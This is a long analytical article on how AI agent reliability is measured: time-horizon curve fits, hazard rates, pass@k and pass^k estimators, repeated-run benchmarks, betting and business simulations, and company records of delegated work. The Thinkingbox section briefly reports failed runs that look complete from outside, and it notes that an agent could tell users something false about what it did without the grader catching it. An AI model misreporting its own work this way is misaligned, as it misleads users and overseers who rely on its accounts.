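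The constant-hazard model needs one number per agent, while METR's curve needs two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he judged the fit by eye and asked for a formal test. He also noticed that the model didn't fit human results. People passed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they still passed more than 20%.

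### Weibull curves and a retraction

The formal test came in January 2026. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use when the risk of failure changes with age. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p(t) = (1/2)^[(t / T_50)^k].

With k = 1 this is Ord's model. The hazard rate rises with length if k is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1, as it does for a newborn animal whose first days are the most dangerous.

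Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. If a task becomes twice as long, the new chance of success is the old one raised to the power 2^k, which is about 1.5 when k is 0.6. An agent with that value would pass 35% of tasks at twice its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% obtained by squaring. Better models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent makes random errors throughout.

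In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on February 4, 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. He changed his mind because k, the extra parameter in the new curve, was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. His constant-hazard model had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than an agent's 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

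Hamilton's Weibull curve fits the data better than Ord's curve, but not better than METR's log-logistic curve. In a model-by-model comparison, the Weibull and log-logistic curves each fit better for seven models, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate. With β = 1, its hazard rate is 1/(h + t), which halves between the start of a task and the 50% horizon, h.

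The choice between the two hardly matters for long tasks and matters enormously for high reliability. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 80% horizon | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |

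A tester with a few hundred tasks could not tell the last two columns apart at 20 or 40 hours, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. Ord reports a factor of twenty for the curves fitted to METR's data. He leans slightly towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 can't find its 99% horizon by extending either curve, and has to test the agent on short tasks of the kind they care about.

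### Why the hazard rate may only seem to fall

The title of Ord's retraction goes further than the data support. METR's results record whether a run passed, but not when a failed run went wrong. The success rates at one hour and eight hours come from different tasks. Nobody has followed a set of runs through an eight-hour task and seen fewer of them fail in the later hours.

Pooling different tasks can produce a falling hazard rate even if no single task has one, as the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

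In one case, a mixture of constant hazard rates reproduces METR's curve exactly. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard rate λ, but that λ varies from task to task with an exponential distribution whose mean is 1/h. The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t),

with the integral running over all positive λ. That is the log-logistic curve with β = 1, the slope measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 can also arise as a blend of constant hazard rates. So a k below 1, however statistically significant, cannot by itself rule out Ord's original idea for each separate task.

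It can't rule out a rising hazard rate either. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, half are hard, and both kinds get riskier by the hour:

| Hour | Hazard, easy tasks | Hazard, hard tasks | Success on tasks of this length | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 70% | 54.5% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 3% | 80% | 48.3% | 11.5% |

In every task, agents become more likely to fail as they go on, but an analyst who saw only the last two columns would conclude the opposite. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with the rising error rates that some controlled experiments found within runs.

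There is good evidence that an agent's chance of success varies between METR tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. Across all the agents, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be about 60% if success depended only on a task's length and the runs were independent.

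Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR records a two-hour task as a six-hour one, an agent that passes it appears to have completed six hours of work. Using tasks that several people completed, METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. To estimate how this affects the results, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. In this extrapolation, the Weibull 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 39% and the 80% horizon rose by 9%, which implies that k rises from about 0.50 to about 0.66. The extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that noise accounts for only part of the apparent decline.

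Hamilton's k of 0.37 for humans has a similar weakness. It pools people of different abilities, and those who have not yet failed on long tasks are probably the more able ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 for METR's human results. People may well be better than agents at recovering from mistakes, but the difference in k is weak evidence of that.

Hamilton adds that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in these data because METR's long tasks also tend to be hard. To learn how the hazard rate changes within a run, researchers need to lengthen a task without making it harder in other ways, or record when each run first went wrong. The pooled curve is still useful for predicting the success rate of someone who draws tasks at random from a mix like METR's.

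### What METR's own checks found

The published horizons depend partly on choices in the analysis, and METR set out to measure how much. It had recently found that its fitting procedure mistakenly included an extra term, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks also distort the horizon estimates. The log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

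METR then tried about ten other curves. Reasonable alternatives cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A log-logistic curve with a single slope for all agents predicted best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual one. A single slope gives every agent the same ratio between its horizons, and METR's figures put the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, well below the third that a constant hazard rate would give. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working week would then have an 80% horizon of about one working day, if the ratio holds for the longer tasks in the new suite.

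The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR's confidence intervals account for it, and they often extend by a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five long research tasks where the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

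### A typical task and a random one

An "80% horizon of one hour" could mean that the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, or that it has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task picked at random. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the second meaning is the one that matters in practice, and that the two can differ widely.

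An agent might face five one-hour tasks. It passes the three of average difficulty 90% of the time, an easier one 99% of the time and a harder one 30% of the time. Its chance on a task picked at random is therefore about 80%, not the 90% it has on a task of average difficulty. The hard task is 60 points below 90%, but the easy one is only 9 points above, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Around a success rate of 50%, there is as much room above as below, so the two chances agree.

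Moss fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty, which depends only partly on its length. The model estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had estimated the horizon for tasks of average difficulty and overstated the horizon users would experience by roughly a factor of ten.

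Thomas Kwa of METR and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the group, disputed this in the discussion below the article. METR fits its curve to the results for all tasks, so the hard tasks at about a given length already pull it down. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the horizon for average tasks, but doubted that it properly gives the horizon for random tasks either.

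Barry had built a similar model, using the random-task definition, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He thinks his results differ from Moss's because of tasks that nobody has timed. A bad guess at a task's length makes the task look unusually hard or easy, and Moss's model treats that error as real variation in difficulty. For the newest model in the discussion, probably Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's gave 42 minutes.

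Moss is right to distinguish two meanings of an 80% horizon, but his factor of ten is probably wrong. Anyone reporting an 80% horizon should say which meaning applies, because the one for randomly drawn tasks is what matters to a user who doesn't choose tasks by difficulty. The gap between the two depends on how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which better human timings would help estimate more precisely.

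### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Every curve so far assumes that difficulty rises smoothly with length. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept METR's logistic formula but replaced the logarithm of length with a curve, shared by all the models, that could take any smooth shape as long as it never fell. Their second version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs.

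The resulting curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

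This is hard to reconcile with a literal survival curve. If agents risked failure in each minute of work, 28 extra minutes should lower their success rate. It seems more likely that the suite's half-hour tasks happen to be easy for a language model. Some may be slow for people because they involve a lot of typing or reading, which a model does in seconds.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fitting. Both versions predicted better than the shared-slope log-logistic curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so estimates for recent agents change little. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential trend as an observed fact.

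They also computed an ability score for each model from its results on every task, without using task lengths. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how the models' ability has grown, even where its conversion into human time is inaccurate.

The same problem could recur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian worked with tasks of up to 30 hours and see no reason why longer ones should continue the straight line. If week-long tasks are no harder for agents than two-day ones, horizons will rise sharply without much change in ability. If week-long tasks are far harder, horizons will stop rising even while agents keep improving.

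## What repeated runs of the same task show

A 50% success rate at some task length could mean that an agent passes every such task half the time, or that it always passes half of them and never passes the rest. Testers can tell these cases apart only by repeating each task. METR ran each task six times and found a mixture of the two for GPT-5, which passed all six runs on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and failed all six on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of those tasks.

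### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. Researchers use it to test code generation because a program can check every attempt and keep one that works. The newer one, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where a company needs the same request to go right every time.

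In τ-bench, agents served simulated customers of a shop and an airline, looking up and changing records under a written policy. A run passed if the final database matched the one correct result and the replies contained the required information. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, passed about 61% of runs in the shop, but its chance of passing all eight runs of the same task (pass^8) was about 25%.

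If an agent passes task i with probability p_i and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k and pass^k = p_i^k.

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average of these values over all its tasks. Both equal the benchmark average when k = 1, but they diverge as k grows. An agent with a 60% chance of succeeding at a task has a pass@8 of 99.9% and a pass^8 of 1.7%.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

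A tester doesn't know p_i, only that the agent succeeded in c of n runs. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for the task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of those choices that contain only successes. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Both are unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average if the tester repeated the whole experiment many times. A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, puts the observed success rate into the formula and gives (c/n)^k.

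The unbiased and plug-in estimates can differ widely. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the tester wants to estimate pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate is 0.8^8, or 17%.

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AgentWorld* and read the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. That is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 17%. With ten runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. For this agent, the estimates average 17% over many experiments, but in any one experiment, one more success or failure can move the estimate from one of these values to the next.

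The plug-in estimate is exactly right in the example only because the agent happened to succeed at its true rate. Over many experiments of ten runs, it would average 29%, which is too high, because lucky results raise the eighth power more than unlucky ones lower it. The unbiased estimate is therefore better for averaging over many tasks, where its errors largely cancel. Neither estimate is much use for a single task unless n is far larger than k.

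Agarwal and colleagues' results show how sensitive the measure is. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each of 19 combinations of a task and a simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a customer could have a refund, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of its 16 runs (88% or 94%), depending on the personality. That one extra success raised pass^8 from 23% to 50%.

### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

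*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on repeated runs. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance and two internal help desks. A typical task is to change a booking or grant an employee access to a program. The agent talks to a simulated user, and a run passes only if the records end up with all the required changes and no others. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task.

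| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of tasks | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average but fail in different ways. Astra usually either completes a task reliably or cannot do it at all. Kimi K3 completes nearly every task at least once (its pass@20 is 93.9%) but completes few consistently. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, its pass^20, the chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, would be about 0.002%.

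Differences between tasks account for about 85% of Astra's variation and a little under half of Kimi K3's, as estimated from the published standard errors. The rest is random variation between runs of the same task.

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 46.9% for Astra and 17.6% for Kimi K3, slightly above the shares in the table. They used the plug-in estimate, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a value of 0.95^20, or 36%. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 5's published figure of 47.5% matches its exact share of always-passed tasks, so they may have used the unbiased estimate for that model. If so, its lead over Astra is larger than the published figures suggest.

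An agent with a 97% chance of completing a task would pass 20 runs in a row more than half the time, so a perfect record of 20 runs doesn't prove that it will always succeed. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the success rate is above about 86%.

Kimi K3's high pass@20 would help a user who can recognise a failed run, undo it and try again. That is difficult in many business systems. In 67% of failed runs across 12 of the models, the agent had called a tool that changes records, received no explicit error in its last tool response and ended the conversation normally, so the run looked complete from the outside. In 43% of failed runs, the agent left behind an unwanted change. A real customer's second attempt would start from whatever the first one left, not from a freshly reset database.

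The scores may also overstate how well the agents did, because the grading for 477 of the 507 tasks doesn't cover the agent's final message. On those tasks, a run can pass even if the agent tells the user something false about what it did.

### Why the same task comes out differently

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 passed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore passed about 42% of tasks in some runs but not others.

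Random word choice does not explain all of the variation between runs. When the researchers made three smaller models always choose their most likely next word, all three still passed some tasks in one run and failed them in the next. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

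Unclear instructions mattered more for the strongest models. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Part of the apparent unreliability therefore came from agents interpreting the same vague request in different reasonable ways. A user who knows what she wants could reduce this variation by giving more specific instructions, although she may not know in advance which details the agent will misread.

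Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the researchers made small changes to the desktop's appearance between runs, none of them relevant to the task. Repeated runs in an identical environment may therefore overstate how consistent an agent will be on a real computer.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, with three runs each, and introduced temporary faults such as timeouts. The faults hardly changed pass@3, the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three runs, but lowered pass^3, the share it completed in all three, by up to 24 percentage points. The agents could still do the tasks, but less dependably.

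Coding agents show the same pattern. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 284 tasks that involved explaining, testing and reorganising code. The table compares some of its results with those from the desktop tests. The last column shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| Agent and test | Average success | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were alike |
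|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, desktop | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, desktop | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, coding | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |

In every row, pass^3 is well below the average success rate but far above the value in the last column. Agents are less consistent than their averages might suggest, but more consistent than cubing those averages would predict.

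### One task many times, or many tasks once

Suppose one user asks an agent for the same report every Monday, and another brings it a different task each time. If the first user's task is a random pick from the benchmark, the chance that all k of her runs succeed is

(p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_N^k) / N,

which is pass^k. If the second user draws each task at random, his chance of k successes is the benchmark average to the power k, or p^k. Because an average of powers is at least the power of the average, the user who repeats one task has the better odds.

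With GPT-6 Astra and k = 20, the first user's chance is about 46% and the second's is 0.002%. The choice of agent also matters more to the first user, whose chance falls to about 13% with Kimi K3. Someone with three different tasks has nearly the same chance with either agent, 20% with Astra and 19% with Kimi K3.

Many users fall between these extremes. If someone needs two different desktop tasks done three times each, GPT-5's chance of succeeding all six times is 0.454², or about 21%. For six different tasks done once each, it is 0.576^6, or about 4%.

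The first user's 46% is an average over people with different tasks. About 29% of people who give Astra a single task to repeat would see it fail all 20 times. Like the accountant who works only with spreadsheets, each of these people has a long-run success rate that depends on her own task, not the benchmark average.

A person who repeats one task can learn from a trial. The variation between tasks implies that if Astra passes a randomly chosen task once, it will pass the same task again about 94% of the time. If it fails once, its chance of passing the next attempt is about 9%. For Kimi K3 the figures are 77% and 30%, so a single trial is much less informative.

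These calculations assume that runs of the same task are independent and that p_i stays the same. In practice, the company behind the agent may update the model, or the agent may find files left over from its previous run. If failures cluster, k successes in a row will be more common than p_i^k predicts. The figure for different tasks also assumes that the user draws them independently from the benchmark's mix of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of Thinkingbox's retail runs but 8.3% of its car-insurance runs, so its overall average of 32.1% is far from the pass rate an employee in either business would see.

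Pass^8 applies to Agarwal and colleagues' example of eight users in a row only if all eight make the same request. If their requests differ, the benchmark average raised to the eighth power is a better estimate of the chance that the agent succeeds with all eight.

### Betting through a football season

In the tests described so far, nothing of value carries over between runs. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a long series of bets in which money does carry over. Each agent starts with a bankroll, normalised to £100,000, and bets on English Premier League matches through the 2023–24 season. It has historical data and can build models to predict results. After each of 120 matchdays, it continues with whatever money it has left.

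The researchers score each matchday by the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the sum over a season divided by the number of matchdays is that season's growth rate. The headline results, however, are each model's mean return over the five seasons it played.

| Model | Mean return | Best season | Worst season |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
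| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The mean, best and worst returns are enough to bound the long-run growth rate. Apart from its best and worst seasons, GPT-5.4's other three must have averaged a loss of about 13.6%. Depending on how those three varied, the mean logarithm of the factors by which its bankroll changed over the five seasons lies between −0.136 and −0.109. A user whose bankroll carried over from one such season to the next would lose between 10% and 13% per season in the long run, compared with the mean loss of 7.9%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a mean loss of 11.2%, the same calculation gives a long-run loss of 14% to 16% per season.

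The other three models each lost everything at least once, which makes their growth rates minus infinity. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best season was almost as good as GPT-5.4's, but Gemini ended at least one of its other four seasons with nothing, so a user would want to see more than one season.

For the two strongest models, the gap between the averages accounts for only a few percentage points. They lost money mainly because their predictions were worse than the bookmakers', whose odds also included a margin of about 5.3%. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor with no advantage over the market should bet nothing. The rules required at least one bet per matchday, but it could be as small as a penny. GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets in one season after concluding that it couldn't beat the market.

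Other agents mishandled their stakes. In one season, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a cautious version of the Kelly criterion but never managed to use it. It eventually bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on the match between Burnley and Luton by accident. In seven of the 25 seasons, the agent had code for Kelly betting but never ran it when placing bets.

All five attempts by each model used the same fixtures and results, so they show how much an agent's choices vary but not how it would do in a different season. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may bet better.

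### Shops and companies

Results from simulated businesses are also usually reported as a mean, which can hide large differences between runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early test with a simulated vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered products and managed its business competently in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that it was closing the business. It later complained about fees charged after the "termination".

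*KiranaBench* (2026), which simulates 30 days in a neighbourhood shop in India, publishes the profit from every run. Gemma 4 lost an average of 3,730 rupees, but its runs ranged from a profit of 37,226 to a loss of 40,762, both far from that average.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated software company that starts with $1 million. It reports that only three models finished above that amount in the best of their three runs. Like pass@3, this measure is generous, because a model with a one-in-three chance of finishing ahead in each run would do so at least once in three runs about 70% of the time.

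| Test | Runs per model | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 5 | Mean final money |
| Online shops, Fan and colleagues | 5 | Mean final assets, largest falls, bankrupt runs |
| Trading shop, Pan and colleagues | 10 | Mean final net worth, share of runs that lost money |
| Software company, *CEO-Bench* | 3 | Cash over time in each run, best run |
| Football betting, Grady and colleagues | 5 | Mean, best and worst return, bankrupt runs |

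For each run, Fan and colleagues divide the biggest drop in total assets by the highest value reached. Of their measures, this comes closest to what an owner would experience. Five of the 18 models lost more than half of their peak value in an average run. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus spent three fifths of its money on stock in January, never sold enough to recover it, and had a negative bank balance by May.

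To estimate a growth rate over time as well, a reader would need the final value of each run.

### Trading contests

Market trading is closer to the multiplying coin gamble, because a fund that reinvests its profits gains or loses a percentage of what it has. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that when a language model makes each trade itself, its Sharpe ratio can range from −1 to +2 on identical market data. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to volatility, so the same model could appear to invest badly in one run and very well in the next. Repeated runs were much more alike when the model instead wrote a fixed trading strategy as code.

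In live contests, all the agents also trade through the same short period of market history. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models trade US shares and bet on a prediction market for 50 days, according to *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026). Running more copies of an agent would not add market histories, and the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. The 2026 paper cites a finding that ten agents built on one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. An average over ten such accounts could therefore look precise but depend mostly on one shared bet.

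Tests on several historical periods show this risk better. *EvolveTrade* (2026) ran each agent three times per period and published the mean and standard deviation. With GPT-5-mini, its simplest agent gained 1.89% in January 2025 and 4.15% in September, but lost 5.06% in another period that year. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.66 percentage points, so the choice of period mattered far more than variation between runs.

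An investor who went through those three periods in turn would have had a mean return of 0.33% per period and a growth rate over time of 0.25%. The two are close because the gains and losses were small. If she had borrowed enough to make each gain and loss ten times as large, ignoring interest, her mean return would have been 3.3% per period, but her account would have shrunk by about 6% per period.

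## Evidence from agents at work

Benchmarks use fixed tasks and a fresh environment for each run. At work, people choose what to delegate, step in when an agent goes wrong, and keep working in the environment it has changed. Records of this work can show how much users' results differ from a benchmark average, but they are harder to interpret than benchmark results because the tasks change from month to month.

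### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how often coding agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. Its latest estimates, from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), count only tasks that an agent completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
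|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard rate would imply. Tasks in the longer band take about twice as long, so squaring the October rate for the shorter band predicts 21%, well below the estimated 35%. For March, the prediction is 5% and the estimate is 13%. As with METR's data, the two bands contain different tasks, so this doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on.

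The kind of task mattered more than its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

With differences this large, a change in what researchers delegate could raise the average even if the agents stayed the same. If monitoring grew from 30% to 70% of a workload made up of these two kinds of task, the success rate would rise from 41% to 63%, almost as much as it rose in the 2–4 hour band. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, and its records show a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But the records also show researchers delegating more high-level work, which would probably lower the success rate. The doubling since March is therefore good evidence that researchers get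 more finished work from a typical delegated task, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved.

### How OpenAI judged success

Unlike benchmark tasks, researchers' requests usually don't come with a grader. OpenAI therefore used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent, to sort past tasks by result, according to the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI". The company counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish, and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so that report's figures don't continue the September series.

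Leaving out uncertain outcomes can raise or lower the measured success rate. If 20 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and the classifier labels 46% of the other 80 as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Tasks with clear outcomes may also be easier, because the researcher often knew exactly what to ask for.

The unaided success rate is also lower than the rate at which researchers eventually get what they want. According to the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. If that was true in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, then more than 26% succeeded in total, with or without help. A researcher who steers the agent would succeed at least twice as often as one who leaves it alone, but would spend time that the success rate doesn't include.

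### Benchmark horizons and company records

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the companies' internal records with time horizons from benchmarks. He estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam took Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

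He also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check. The figures in the table come from fitting METR's log-logistic curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve through both bands, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. Where the curves disagree, the table gives the range.

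| Internal horizon at OpenAI | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35–51 minutes | about 2 h 10 min |
| 80% | 3–13 minutes | 10–16 minutes |

Naam's 12-minute figure falls within the October range. But both curves have to be extrapolated far below the shorter band to reach an 80% success rate, and they give different growth rates for that horizon. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. The 50% horizon, which is closer to the data, doubled every 3.7 to 5 months between March and October. In METR's latest benchmark trend, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the gap at a 50% success rate may be growing only slowly.

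The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate. On METR's new suite, recent models have a 50% horizon of about one working week, roughly 18 times OpenAI's internal figure of a little over two hours.

The benchmark horizons behind the ratios of 33 and 41 are more credible than the one behind the ratios of 133 and 177. The smaller ratios compare each company's records with the estimated horizon of its own model. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, those 80% horizons are a little over six hours, close to the one working day that METR's results suggest. The larger ratios use an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. By METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, that would imply a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks, well above METR's measurement for recent models.

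### Why the gap is so large

Compounding errors within a task are probably not the main cause of the gap. A benchmark horizon comes from complete runs, so it already includes compounding. Compounding could explain the gap only if real work contains more steps per hour of human time, or harder steps. Even then, success rates should be high on very short tasks and fall steeply as tasks get longer. If Naam's estimate is right, agents at OpenAI already fail a fifth of tasks that would take a person 12 minutes, and the published bands show a fairly gentle decline in success on longer tasks.

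Some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to get a result that the data don't support. Naam lists this among the objections he received. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. If an agent's odds of success on the possible tasks halve each time a task's length doubles, and 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, its 50% horizon shrinks by 30% and its 80% horizon by 75%. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. This could explain why the gap is wider at 80% than at 50%.

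Missing context would have a similar effect. Benchmark authors write their instructions for a stranger, while a researcher may leave out things that every colleague knows. Context also affects how long a task takes a person. METR times people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows it, OpenAI would record the same work as a shorter task than METR would.

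OpenAI's measure is also stricter than METR's in one respect. A researcher can step in before the agent has finished, and the run then no longer counts as unaided, even if it would have succeeded anyway. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. If interruptions occurred at random at that rate, 61% of ten-turn sessions would have at least one. Real interruptions probably cluster in difficult sessions, but longer tasks give a user more chances to intervene, however well the agent is doing.

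The choice of tasks probably accounts for a large part of the gap. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them. Much real research has no such check. Researchers at OpenAI complained about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly speeding up the whole process.

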